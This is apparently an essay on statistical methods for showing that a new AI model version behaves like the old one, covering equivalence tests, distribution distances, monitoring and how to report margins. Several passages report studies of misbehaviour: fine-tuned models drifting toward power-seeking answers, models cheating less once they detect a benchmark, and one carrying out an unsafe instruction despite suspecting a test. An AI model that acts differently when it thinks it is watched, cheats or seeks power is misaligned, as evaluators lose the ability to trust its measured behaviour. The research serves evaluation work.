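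A judge can make the same mistake twice, so even consistent ratings need an outside check for accuracy. On hard problems where a program could verify the result, correct answers received an average rating of 6.07 and wrong ones 2.45, and no wrong answer scored six or more. The drift study's classifier was consistent but less accurate. It gave 98.5% of 600 replies the same label twice, but in a test on medical advice it marked only 77% of known harmful answers as harmful. It marked every known correct answer as safe, so J was 0.77, and it would make a difference in harmful advice look almost a quarter smaller than it is.

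### Ceiling effects

A scale can't show an improvement in an answer that already has the top score, or a decline too small to lower that score. In the study of cheaper models, 68% of the original Qwen's answers received the top score of seven, including every answer to an arithmetic problem.

The ratings can detect arithmetic errors. One of the layer-skipping controls got eight of the 40 arithmetic problems wrong and lost 1.24 points on them, so Kaplan goes too far in concluding that the ratings can't measure arithmetic at all. But the ceiling would have hidden a change to clearer or slightly clumsier explanations. Before running the comparison, an evaluator should look at the old version's scores and, if most are at one end of the scale, write harder prompts or a more demanding rubric.

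### A change that appeared only with reasoning off

The drift study tested versions of two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, whose behaviour Kaplan had deliberately changed. Kaplan fine-tuned the models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from 0 to 100%, which produced a graded series of positive controls. Qwen can reason before it answers, and Llama does not.

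The self-interest questions ask whether a model would take more resources, access or influence than its task requires. Every version answered 180 prompts twice (30 questions, each in six wordings). Llama 3.3 70B classified each answer as aligned or not. Kaplan compared the harmful versions with the 0% version because fine-tuning can change a model even when the advice is correct. For example, fine-tuning Llama on correct advice alone reduced its refusals of harmful requests by 19 points.

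The null tests gave the expected results. Across 40 comparisons of a version with itself on self-interest, two of the 95% intervals excluded zero. The changes in the share of aligned answers, in percentage points relative to the 0% version, were:

| Share of harmful answers in training | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not trained |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not trained |
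| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, the 90% interval for the 75% version runs from −2.9 to +0.9, so this version is within ±3 points of the 0% version. With reasoning off, the same weights give aligned answers 30 points less often.

The test could detect a change with reasoning on, since it detected the 12-point drop in the 100% version. Kaplan calculates a minimum detectable drift, the smallest change the test would detect 80% of the time. On self-interest, it was 3.2 points for the 75% version with reasoning on, 6.5 to 8 points in comparisons with reasoning off, and about 8 to 11 points for Llama. For harmful requests, which had only 35 questions, it was 11 to 23 points.

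A ceiling explains some of the gap between the two settings. The 0% version gave aligned answers 96.6% of the time with reasoning on and 87.8% with it off. With reasoning off, the harmful training multiplied the odds of an answer that wasn't aligned by about five, which lowered the aligned rate by about 30 points. The same increase in odds with reasoning on would have lowered it by only about 12 points. The observed drop with reasoning on was 1.2 points, so reasoning must have suppressed most of the change, as Kaplan also concludes.

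The ceiling also makes the minimum detectable drift misleading. Measured in odds, a 3.2-point drop from 96.6% is equivalent to a drop of nearly 10 points from 87.8%. The test with reasoning on is therefore no better at detecting a change in disposition, even though its threshold in points is much smaller.

The bound of ±3 points is also less secure than it looks, because it comes from the data, as the smallest round number that contains the interval. Kaplan compares such bounds with a reference of ±5 points but acknowledges not having set it before taking the measurements. A second version, trained on the same data with a different random seed, had an interval from −4.3 to 0.0, which fits within ±5 but not ±3.

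Kaplan also ran the 75% and 0% versions on different servers when reasoning was on. The unmodified model's score differed by 2.8 points between two servers, with a 95% interval that excluded zero, although the gap almost vanished when Kaplan left out replies that misunderstood the question. The bound doesn't include this variation between servers. A null test should therefore reproduce every difference between the two versions' runs apart from the model itself, including the server and the date.

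Missing answers can also hide a change. When a version used up its token limit before answering, Kaplan discarded the reply and asked again. In another experiment, Kaplan cut off the reasoning after 4,096 tokens and made the model answer. The 75% version then gave aligned answers 4.4 points less often than the 0% version, a detectable drop.

In Kaplan's preliminary run, the overall score did not detect even the effect of entirely harmful training (the 100% version). With reasoning on, that version's average score across seven dimensions fell by only 2.6 points, with an interval from −8.2 to +2.4, although its self-interest score fell by about 18. Averaging over seven dimensions divides a change confined to one of them by seven. The interval was also too wide to show equivalence within five points.

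### Models that recognise a test

All these checks rely on a version behaving the same way in the test as in use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the models would rank the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In all three commercial families, the newest release did best. A new version may therefore recognise tests that its predecessor mistook for real requests, and the measured difference would then combine any change in character with the effect of better test recognition.

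In a small experiment, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) tested two versions of Claude Fable on a task that tempts a model to cheat. In one condition, a line at the start told the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. This doubled the gap between the versions, from 23 points to 46. The results come from a single task, and peralice calls them tentative.

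Developers' own reports leave the size of the effect unclear. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the company's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge model linked a choice Mythos made to internal signs that it was treating the situation as a test, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this changed the model's behaviour.

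Models that recognise a test don't always change their behaviour, and *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, examines recognition and behaviour change separately. In *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. But the paper finds no systematic influence of this suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, the model wrote that refusing might be the "correct" behaviour in a simulated test, then carried out the unsafe instruction.

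Kaplan looked for signs that the models' recognizing a test had affected the drift study. Two judge models rated how much the prompts looked like tests, and the average was six out of seven. Across the 30 self-interest questions, this rating had essentially no correlation with how much the answers drifted. Qwen and its medical versions mentioned being tested in their reasoning on 11% to 15% of prompts. The figure rose to 75% when Kaplan put 100 harmful exchanges in the conversation first, but the answers didn't drift in that condition.

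This gives some reassurance about drift that the model isn't deliberately hiding. But nearly all the prompts looked like tests, so the correlation can't show how the versions would answer ordinary requests. Counting mentions of testing in the reasoning also gives only a lower bound on how often a model recognises a test, because it can do so without writing it down.

A tighter margin doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a share r of everyday requests look like tests. If the versions differ by D₁ on those requests and by D₂ on the rest, users see an overall difference of r × D₁ + (1 − r) × D₂. If all the prompts in an equivalence test look like tests, the result bounds only D₁. For example, if r is 10%, D₁ is zero and D₂ is ten points, users see a nine-point difference, but with enough data the versions would pass at any margin.

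An evaluator can reduce the risk by drawing prompts from real use, and by running the same prompts with and without a line announcing a test to see whether the gap between the versions changes. An evaluator with access to a model's internals can also look for changes that don't appear in the answers. In the drift study, when 75% of the training data were harmful, an internal measure of power-seeking had moved 71% of the way to its level in the version trained on 100% harmful data, although the answers with reasoning on had barely changed. But training on correct advice alone had already moved the measure, by about twice as much as the harmful content added. An internal measure can therefore show that a version has changed without showing that its behaviour has become worse. Kaplan did not test any of these defences against a model that deliberately hides a change.

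## Testing many traits or the whole distribution of responses

A developer who says that a new version behaves like the old one is usually making a claim about many traits, and users may care about some that nobody thought to measure. An evaluator can test a list of traits together or compare the two versions' whole distributions of responses.

### Every trait, or these particular traits

Suppose an evaluator tests ten traits, each with its own margin, and will declare the versions equivalent only if all ten pass. The evaluator can run each test at the usual 5% level because, as with the two tests in TOST, adding a requirement can't raise the chance of falsely declaring equivalence. For example, if the versions differ in honesty by at least the margin, the honesty test alone limits that chance to 5%. Berger and Hsu also discuss drugs that must match on several measurements.

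That reasoning no longer holds if the evaluator tests ten traits and reports equivalence on whichever pass. If the versions differ by exactly the margin on all ten and the tests are independent, the report has a 40% chance of including at least one false claim. *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn's "Blood Simple" with a response by Senn* (Berger and Senn, 2014) contrasts the two ways of combining tests. When a single rejection is enough to support a claim, each test needs a stricter threshold than the overall error rate. The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests, giving 0.5% for each of ten traits. Holm's method is slightly more lenient. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/10, the next with 5%/9 and so on, and stops at the first failure.

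*NOLLI* tests whether each of 12 models is equally accurate in English and Korean, within a margin, and uses Holm's correction because it makes a separate claim for each model. All 12 pass, and the largest corrected p-value is about 0.0003. *Response drift across frontier large language models* makes a single claim, that all eight of its models are equivalent. Its 28 pairwise tests need no correction because every pair must pass for the claim to hold, but the result for the most distant pair was doubtful.

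*Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) compares AI-written exam questions with existing ones on a list of quality criteria and finds equivalence on a substantial subset of them, but not all. A finding about a subset needs the correction for multiple testing, because the results determined which criteria were in it. The same applies to a developer who tests ten traits, drops the two that failed and reports equivalence on all eight that remain.

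### The cost in power

Requiring every trait to pass makes it easy to miss equivalence. If each of ten independent tests has 90% power, all ten pass together only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the time. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024), which deals with experiments on websites and apps, concludes that all-or-none claims need an adjustment only to the rate of missed findings. For identical versions and independent tests, the adjustment looks like this:

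| Traits | Chance that all pass at 90% power each | Power each trait needs for a 90% chance overall | Extra prompts per trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | none |
| 5 | 59% | 97.9% | 45% |
| 10 | 35% | 99.0% | 63% |
| 20 | 12% | 99.5% | 82% |

Scores for different traits often come from the same answers and rise or fall together, which raises the chance that every trait passes its equivalence test. That chance can't exceed the power of the weakest test, so extra prompts help most for the trait with the noisiest scores or the tightest margin.

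Reporting on particular traits doesn't take fewer prompts. A Bonferroni correction for ten traits raises the number of prompts needed for 90% power on each by about 65%. But if one trait fails its test, the claims about the other nine still hold.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Testing a list of traits can't reveal changes in traits that aren't on the list. A new version might match the old one on refusals, honesty and warmth but start ending every answer with a question. To catch such changes, an evaluator can compare the two versions' distributions of answers, meaning how often each version would give each possible answer.

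Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the distance between two distributions by comparing pairs of answers. It relies on a kernel, a function k that scores how similar two answers are. If X and X′ are two answers from the old version and Y and Y′ two from the new one, and E stands for an average over all such pairs, then:

- MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2 × E[k(X, Y)]

If the versions behave identically, an old answer resembles a new one as much as it resembles another old one, and the result is zero. If each version's answers resemble one another more than they resemble the other version's, the result is positive. The name comes from an equivalent definition of MMD as the largest difference between the two versions' average scores on any scoring rule in a set defined by the kernel.

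Suppose the kernel k is 1 if both answers refuse or both comply, and 0 otherwise. If the refusal rate falls from 90% to 84%, two answers from the old version match 82.0% of the time, two from the new version match 73.1% of the time, and one from each match 77.2% of the time. MMD² is then 0.820 + 0.731 − 2 × 0.772, or about 0.007, and MMD is 0.085. With this kernel, MMD is always √2 times the difference in refusal rates, so it adds no information beyond the rates themselves.

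Richer kernels respond to more kinds of change. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use a kernel that counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token or character. Because this kernel compares wording, it can register a large difference between two answers that mean the same thing, such as "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy". Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) give this example in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*. They use a similarity score based on meaning instead, and warn that a result showing no difference applies only to differences that score can register. Choosing a kernel for a distribution test therefore means deciding what has to stay the same.

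### Two equivalence tests based on MMD

Liu and Gandy turn MMD into an equivalence test by taking as the null hypothesis that the distance is at least Δ. A distance can't be negative, so one test is enough. Their first version uses a normal approximation:

1. Collect answers from both versions and estimate MMD².
2. Subtract Δ².
3. Divide by the standard error, which comes from leaving out one answer at a time and seeing how much the estimate depends on it.
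4. Declare equivalence if the result is below −1.645.

With enough data, this keeps false verdicts of equivalence to 5%. But the estimate of MMD² follows a bell curve only if the true distance is well above zero. At zero, its distribution is skewed and narrows at a different rate as the sample grows. When the margin is small, a distance equal to the margin is close enough to zero that the bell curve fits badly, and the estimated standard error can also be too small. Too many pairs of versions at that distance then pass the equivalence test.

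Most evaluators want a small margin, where the approximation is unreliable, but it also fails on data with many dimensions, which is just as much of a problem for them. Liu and Gandy ran the test on images of handwritten digits, each described by 784 numbers, and it again passed too many distributions that differed by the margin or more. They attribute this to the number of dimensions. Text also has many dimensions, so the test may have the same problem there.

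Their second version avoids the bell curve by using a bootstrap:

1. Estimate MMD between the two samples.
2. Resample the old version's answers and measure the distance between the resample and the original sample. Do the same for the new version and add the two distances.
3. Repeat this many times and take the 95th percentile of the sums as an allowance for noise.
4. Declare equivalence if the estimated MMD plus the allowance is below Δ.

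This works because of the triangle inequality, which means that a direct route is never longer than a detour. The true distance between the versions is therefore at most the distance between the samples plus two sampling errors, which are the distances from each version to its own sample. If the true distance is at least Δ, the versions can pass only if the sampling errors add up to more than the allowance, which happens about 5% of the time.

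This version kept false verdicts under control in all the experiments, but it has less power because it allows for both sampling errors making the versions look more alike by their full amount, when in reality they often partly cancel. In the refusal example, where MMD is a rescaled difference in rates, the bootstrap test needs about 45% more answers than TOST for 80% power when the versions are identical. The extra answers seem worth collecting when comparing whole distributions, where TOST isn't available, but there is no reason to collect them for a single trait.

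Liu and Gandy tested their method on simulated data and digit images, but not on language models. Their theory assumes independent observations, so an evaluator who collects several answers per prompt would have to adapt the resampling.

### Choosing the margin from the desired power

Few people could say whether an MMD of 0.05 matters. Liu and Gandy suggest choosing the margin so that the test has a desired power. The evaluator picks a distance Δ′ at which the versions should nearly always pass, often zero, and sets:

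- Δ = Δ′ + c₉₅ + c₈₀

Here c₉₅ is the noise allowance from the bootstrap, and c₈₀ is the 80th percentile of the same sums. Versions no further apart than Δ′ then pass at least 80% of the time. In the experiments with MMD, identical distributions passed almost every time, so the margin was wider than necessary.

The larger problem is that both noise terms, and so the margin, shrink as the sample grows. With the refusal kernel, a rate near 90% and Δ′ at zero, the rule gives a margin equal to 11.6 points with 200 answers per version, 2.3 points with 5,000 and 0.7 points with 50,000. Any margin based on the budget has the same fault. Liu and Gandy acknowledge that margins chosen this way need a more intuitive interpretation, and suggest relating them to explicit criteria like those in drug regulation.

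The formula is more useful for choosing a sample size than for setting Δ. An evaluator who has justified Δ on other grounds can use a pilot sample to estimate how quickly the noise terms shrink as the number of answers grows, and therefore how many answers the study needs.

### Testing for exact equality

Most distribution tests for language models take sameness as the null hypothesis. Gao and colleagues tested whether companies that sell access to Meta's open Llama models run the weights Meta released. They collected answers from each company and from the reference weights, and calculated the MMD between the two sets. They also compared repeated samples from the reference weights with one another to find how large an MMD chance alone would produce. In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as lower precision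 and hidden watermarks. It flagged 11 of 31 commercial services, and each audit cost less than a dollar.

The audit combined tests in both ways. It accepted two numerical precisions, so a service failed only if it differed significantly from both references. This rule needed no correction for multiple testing. Some services were also tested on three sets of prompts and flagged if they failed on any one, so Gao and colleagues divided the significance level by three for those tests.

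The test did not show that the other 20 services run the reference weights. It would miss many changes like the simulated ones, and it had much less power to tell full precision from half precision. It can also flag changes that hardly matter. For example, it detected that a model had been fine-tuned on computer code, for a single pass through 1,000 examples, from how the model continued Wikipedia paragraphs.

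A model can fail a test of exact equality even if its weights haven't changed. *API-TAIL* (2026) cites experiments in which running a model on different software changed its output, with the same weights and sampling settings. *CertClaim* (2026), a paper on coding agents, objects that these tests compare a service with one reference configuration, so an honest provider that changes its deployment appears to have substituted another model.

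### A test that can run continuously

Richter and colleagues test the null hypothesis that the distance between two versions is at most a tolerance ε. A scoring function rates each answer from 0 to 1 for some behaviour, such as toxicity. A small neural network, φ, then converts each score into a number between −½ and ½. The distance is the largest gap between the two versions' averages that any such network could produce.

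The test works like a series of bets that the versions differ by more than ε, starting with a stake of 1:

1. Both versions answer the next prompt, and the scoring function gives the old answer a score of b and the new one b′.
2. The stake is multiplied by (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′))/e^ε.
3. If the stake has reached 20, the test announces a change and stops.
4. Otherwise, φ trains on all the scores so far, to widen the gap between the two versions' numbers, and the process repeats.

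If φ gives 0.2 for the old answer and −0.1 for the new one, the stake grows by almost 30%, and 12 such results in a row would take it past 20. If the distance is within the tolerance, the multiplier averages at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which is never more than 1, so the stake can't grow on average, regardless of how φ is trained. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%.

Richter and colleagues first set ε to zero and fine-tuned three open models to remove their safety training. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected almost 80% of even the least altered copies within 2,000 answers. When they compared each original model with itself, false alarms stayed below 5%.

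They then fine-tuned five copies of Llama 3, each on a different group of unrelated tasks, which made the copies more toxic. With ε at 0.0038, the test detected all five copies every time within 4,000 answers. It detected a copy less often as they raised ε towards that copy's estimated distance from the original. In a comparison of translation quality, the test nearly always distinguished Llama 3 8B from the multilingual model Aya 23 8B after 100 answers.

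### Why silence is not evidence of equivalence

The translation experiment had a different outcome with larger models. Aya 23 35B scored 0.123 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, and Llama 3 70B scored 0.079. In ten repetitions of up to 600 answers each, the test detected no change. The tolerance, 0.0604, was the estimated effect of adding worked examples to Llama's prompt, which had raised its score to 0.121. Richter and colleagues suggest reasons why the models might be close, but 600 answers may also have been too few to show a difference larger than this generous tolerance. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, because its 5% limit applies only to false alarms and not to missed differences.

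Evidence of equivalence would require betting against the claim that the distance is at least the margin, as Koobs and Koning do in sequential testing. But this distance can't simply be put into such a bet, because it is the largest gap that any network could find. A single network that separates the versions is enough to show that they differ, but if it fails, a better network might still succeed. In a case study on toxicity, estimates of the distance for two altered copies of Llama 3 kept rising until the researchers had used the entire dataset.

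An evaluator might also want a separate tolerance for each of several behaviours. Richter and colleagues suggest running the tests in parallel with a Bonferroni correction. The correction is necessary because an alarm on any one behaviour counts as a change.

### The limits of certifying similarity

Ideally, a distribution test would give an upper limit on total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If total variation were below 0.03, no behaviour, listed or unlisted, could have become three percentage points more or less common.

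*Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance* (Hore and Barber, 2026) proves that no method can provide a useful limit of this kind for continuous data without further assumptions. Any 95% upper limit that is valid for all distributions must equal 1, the largest possible value, at least 95% of the time, even if the two distributions are identical. Continuous measurements never repeat exactly, so two samples have no values in common. They could have come from identical distributions or from two that don't overlap, and collecting more data doesn't help.

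A lower limit on total variation is easier to find. The evaluator can pick any event, such as a refusal, and total variation is at least the difference between the two versions' rates of that event. The evaluator can therefore use data to show that two versions differ in some way, but not that they are alike in every way.

Text is discrete, so the number of possible answers of a given length is finite, but that number is enormous. For K possible outcomes, Hore and Barber cite results showing that even telling identical distributions from clearly different ones can take a sample on the order of K^(2/3). With a trillion possible answers, that is about 100 million responses, and there are far more than a trillion possible paragraphs.

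They address this by adding the same kind of random noise to both sets of data before measuring total variation. The resulting blurred distance ignores differences much finer than the noise. A valid 95% upper limit is the blurred distance between the two samples plus √(1.5 × (1/n + 1/m)), where n and m are the sample sizes. With 5,000 answers from each version, the added term is 0.024. Adding more noise lowers the limit but weakens the claim, because any two distributions look alike with enough noise.

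Even blurring fails when the data have many dimensions. The points lie so far apart that a little blurring doesn't make them overlap, and enough blurring to do so can make the result trivial. The numerical summaries of meaning that Rauba and colleagues use typically have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The limits remain informative if the data lie close to a space with few dimensions, so an evaluator could apply them to three or four trait scores per answer and learn whether any combination of those scores has become much more common. The evaluator would again have to choose a list of traits, but the result would cover combinations that separate tests would miss.

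The impossibility result does not apply to MMD because MMD is a weaker distance. Two versions can be close in MMD and still differ in ways that the kernel weights lightly.

### Giving a distance a meaning

A distribution test covers many kinds of difference, but its margin is hard to interpret. Gao and colleagues compared MMD with differences in accuracy on HumanEval and found only a moderate relationship, with an R² of 0.392. Some pairs of models were far apart in MMD even though both models were nearly always wrong, because they were wrong in different ways. A margin on MMD is therefore of little use for judging how much accuracy could have changed.

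Known differences can supply a scale. Gao and colleagues measured the distances between 13 models using the same prompts and kernel. On Wikipedia text, the Llama 3 8B that the company Perplexity served was 0.03 from the reference weights. Llama 3 8B was also about 0.03 from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 0.04 from two small models by other developers. A reader who has never heard of kernels can see that a margin of 0.03 would be absurd, since it would barely exclude a different company's model. (Their figures are for MMD², so 0.03 corresponds to 0.17 on Liu and Gandy's scale.)

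Richter and colleagues chose their tolerances in the same way. For toxicity, 0.0038 was the estimated distance between Llama 3 and itself with different sampling settings, and 0.076 was its distance from a copy trained to refuse less. An evaluator could measure the distance to a past update that users accepted and to a version that they rejected, then set the margin between those two distances. All the distances have to be measured with the same prompts, kernel and answer length. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) uses the MMD of Gao and colleagues to rank the probable base models of a fine-tuned model, but setting a margin requires the size of the distances, not just their order.

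Mixing answers from two models gives reference points between known distances. If an evaluator replaces a share λ of the old version's answers to each prompt with another model's answers, the MMD from the original is λ times the MMD between the two models, so MMD² scales by λ². The MMD² between Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo is 0.03, so replacing one in ten of Llama's answers with GPT-3.5 Turbo's would give an MMD² of 0.03 × 0.01, or 0.0003. A margin of 0.0003 is easier to picture as allowing less change than that replacement would cause. The mixtures can also serve as graded positive controls.

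Two changes can shift the distribution of responses by the same distance but differ greatly in importance. A switch to bullet points could shift it further than a new habit of inventing references. An evaluator should therefore measure the distances produced by several harmless changes and several harmful ones. If some harmless changes produce larger distances than some harmful ones, no margin will separate the two groups, and the evaluator needs another kernel. Rare behaviour needs its own test in any case, because giving dangerous advice in one answer in 1,000 barely shifts the distribution.

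For most version comparisons, the claim of equivalence should rest on named traits with margins that people can judge. A distribution test is more useful for finding changes nobody listed. If every trait passes but the distance between the old and new response distributions is larger than in past updates, the evaluator should read the new answers that least resemble the old ones, name what has changed, and test that trait on a fresh set of prompts.

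## Reading and reporting the result

Readers can easily take "equivalent", "meaningfully different" or "inconclusive" to mean more than the test showed. The verdict alone is also of little use to a reader who would have chosen another margin.

### What each verdict means

In the warmth example, the equivalence result supports only the claim that the two versions' average warmth differs by less than three points on prompts like these, in this configuration. The new version is still colder by a statistically significant amount, so the result doesn't mean that warmth is unchanged.

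The chance that a particular verdict of equivalence is wrong can differ from the 5% error rate, because it also depends on how many of the tested updates shift the trait. Suppose a developer tests 100 updates this way, of which 50 leave warmth unchanged and 50 shift it by exactly three points. About 49 of the unchanged versions and two or three of the shifted ones pass, so roughly 5% of the passes are wrong. If only ten updates leave warmth unchanged and 90 shift it, about ten unchanged versions and four or five shifted ones pass, so almost a third of the passes are wrong.

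"Meaningfully different" means the average has moved by more than the margin, in a known direction, and the interval shows by how much. With a five-point drop, for example, the 95% interval runs from −6.5 to −3.5, and the evaluator can say the new version is at least 3.5 points colder. Whether that is a reason to reject the new version depends on the trait and the direction.

An inconclusive result means the study could not establish whether the versions are equivalent. The evaluator can't report it as "no change found", and should also avoid "not equivalent", which many readers will take to mean "different". The interval is more informative than the label. With a margin of three, intervals from −5.2 to −2.8 and from −5.6 to +2.4 are both inconclusive, but the first suggests a change that probably matters, while the second gives very little information.

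### Three compressed models and their average

Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, studied steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour, in this case the tone of its answers. Steering can also make a model worse at other tasks. They measured this as the loss of accuracy on 200 school maths problems, and tested whether the loss changed when the weights were stored in 8 or 4 bits instead of the usual 16. The margin was ±3 percentage points, and they repeated each measurement five times with fresh prompts and problems. The table gives the change in accuracy loss, with 90% intervals. A positive number means that steering lowers accuracy more in the compressed model than in the 16-bit one.

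| Model | 8-bit copy | 4-bit copy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.1 (−3.9 to +1.6) | +1.4 (−1.6 to +4.3) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.2 (−3.9 to +6.3) | +1.2 (−5.5 to +7.9) |
| Mistral 7B | −2.4 (−7.0 to +2.2) | −8.0 (−13.5 to −2.4) |
| All three pooled | −1.0 (−2.6 to +0.7) | −1.7 (−6.7 to +3.3) |

All six results for single models are inconclusive. For Llama and Mistral, the 8-bit intervals are wider than the range from −3 to +3, so those copies could not have shown equivalence whatever the estimate. Bhandari and Wade expected this because their power analysis gave a near-zero chance of showing equivalence for a single model. The interval for 4-bit Mistral excludes zero but crosses −3, so that result is still inconclusive.

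The pooled 8-bit interval lies inside the margin, so the average change in cost across models counts as equivalent to zero, but this doesn't establish equivalence for any single model. If the true changes varied between models with a standard deviation of three points around an average of zero, about a third of models would be outside the margin. Bhandari and Wade estimated zero variation between their three models, but they acknowledge that three models give an imprecise estimate. Someone who runs Llama should therefore rely on Llama's own interval, which includes cost increases of more than six points.

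The paper calls the pooled result descriptive because its preregistered analysis requires 12 combinations of model and behaviour, and the study had three. But elsewhere it claims that steering a compressed model "costs what it costs" at full precision, and the 4-bit results don't show that the two costs are equal.

The verdict also applies only to the accuracy lost to steering. Without any steering, Mistral's accuracy was 54.5% at full precision, 48.0% in 8 bits and 36.5% in 4 bits. The 8-bit copy therefore lost 6.5 percentage points, more than twice the margin, before steering began.

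### The tightest margin the data support

The data-dependent margin is the tightest margin at which the data in hand would support equivalence. With TOST, it is the distance from zero to the farther end of the 90% interval:

- data-dependent margin = |d| + 1.65 × SE

For the warmth scores, this is 1.6 + 1.65 × 0.75, or about 2.8 points. The versions would pass with any margin above that and fail with any below it, so this one number gives the result of TOST at every margin. Readers can compare it with their own needs:

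| Reader | Largest acceptable change | What the result means for them |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of a coding tool | 8 points | Equivalent, with plenty of room |
| Operator of an office assistant | 4 points | Equivalent |
| Maker of a companion app | 2 points | Inconclusive |

The app maker needs more data. If the true difference is −1.6, showing equivalence within two points with 80% power would take about 8,700 prompts. A reader who minds a change in only one direction can use the interval itself, which runs from −2.8 to −0.4. Someone worried only that the new version might be too warm can already rule that out.

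Koobs and Koning argue that evaluators should report this margin instead of a pass or fail. They trace the idea back to Westlake's work on drug equivalence. If μ is the size of the true difference and α the error level, fixed in advance, their guarantee for the data-dependent margin Δ̂ is:

- P(μ < Δ̂) ≥ 1 − α

The error guarantee holds even though the margin, Δ̂, comes from the data. Δ̂ can be smaller than the true difference only if the test whose margin equals that difference wrongly rejects its null hypothesis. This happens at most 5% of the time, whether or not the evaluator knows which test it is.

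The guarantee carries over to any loss that never falls as the difference grows. If L(μ, a) is the loss from taking action a when the true difference is μ, then:

- P(L(μ, a) ≤ L(Δ̂, a)) ≥ 1 − α

Suppose an operator expects to lose 50 customers for every point by which warmth changes. With a margin of 2.84 points, the bound is 142 customers. If the operator gives the new version to only half its customers, the bound is 71. The guarantee holds for either action, even if the operator chooses after seeing the data and has other reasons not to take the action with the lowest bound.

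A pass-or-fail result is enough when the loss depends only on whether the difference reaches a fixed threshold, as in a contract that sets a penalty for any change of three points or more. Koobs and Koning think such cases are rare, because people wouldn't find margins so hard to choose if their losses jumped at a particular point.

A gradual loss can still lead to a fixed margin. If keeping the old version costs as much as losing 150 customers, the operator breaks even at a three-point change. An operator who chooses whichever action has the lower bound then replaces the old version whenever Δ̂ is below three, which is the same rule as TOST with a three-point margin. The data-dependent margin is therefore most useful when the evaluator doesn't know readers' break-even points.

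### Choosing the error level afterwards

The guarantee holds only if the developer fixes α in advance. For the warmth scores, the margin is 2.56 points at α = 10%, 2.84 at 5% and 3.35 at 1%. If the developer looks at all three and then reports the most convenient one, the guarantee no longer holds.

Koobs and Koning use e-values to allow that choice. An e-value is calculated from the data and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true, so a large e-value is evidence against the null. It is like the gambler's money in the betting tests used for continuous monitoring. The evaluator calculates an e-value for every margin, testing the claim that the difference is at least that large. The data-dependent margin is the smallest margin whose e-value reaches 1/α, which is 20 at the 5% level.

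If A is the error level that someone picks after seeing all the margins, the new guarantee is:

- E[P(μ ≥ Δ̂ | A)/A] ≤ 1

On average, the real chance that the margin is too small, divided by the error level claimed for it, is at most 1. Claims made at the 1% level may still be wrong more than 1% of the time.

The freedom to choose also makes the margins wider. Using an e-value tuned to a true difference of zero, and treating the standard error as known, the warmth scores give:

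| Error level | Margin if the level is fixed in advance | Margin if someone may choose the level afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.56 points | 3.69 points |
| 5% | 2.84 points | 3.87 points |
| 1% | 3.35 points | 4.24 points |

An evaluator who can commit to the 5% level in advance should do so, because choosing the level later makes the smallest difference the test can rule out about a point larger here. E-values are more useful when several teams test the same two versions, because e-values from independent studies can be multiplied. If one team gets an e-value of 4 and another gets 5 against the hypothesis that the versions differ by three points or more, the product is 20, which is enough to show equivalence at the 5% level.

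### Objections to margins taken from the data

Campbell and Gustafson (2021), in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*, object that a test against the data-dependent margin always passes, because the evaluator sets the margin just outside the interval. Such a test would declare any two versions equivalent, so its error rate isn't controlled. In their simulations, the rate of false passes rises as the margin depends more closely on the data, and stays at or below 5% only when the margin is independent of the data.

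They also discuss an objection the statistician Tie-Hua Ng made in 2003. Ng imagined a researcher who specifies a huge number of margins in advance, tests them all, and claims equivalence at the narrowest one that passes. Because the hypotheses are nested, this doesn't raise the error rate, but the chance of confirming the claim in a second trial approaches one half. For the warmth scores, if the true difference is −1.6, a second study with 400 new prompts would pass at a margin of 2.84 only if its estimate was above −1.6, which happens half the time. Ng concluded that the method was exploratory and unacceptable for confirmatory testing.

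Koobs and Koning reply that both objections again treat the margin as a test. They judge a procedure by how useful its guarantee is to the people making decisions, not by whether anyone can control the error rate of a hypothesis chosen from the data. They consider their guarantee more useful than a fixed-margin test's and no less formal.

The reply succeeds if the evaluator presents the number as an upper limit, as in "The difference is below 2.8 points, with 95% confidence." It would be empty to say that the versions passed an equivalence test with a margin of 2.8 points, because they could not have failed. Ng's calculation is correct, but it applies to any confidence limit and doesn't make this one wrong. It does mean that a replication needs a larger sample or a wider margin.

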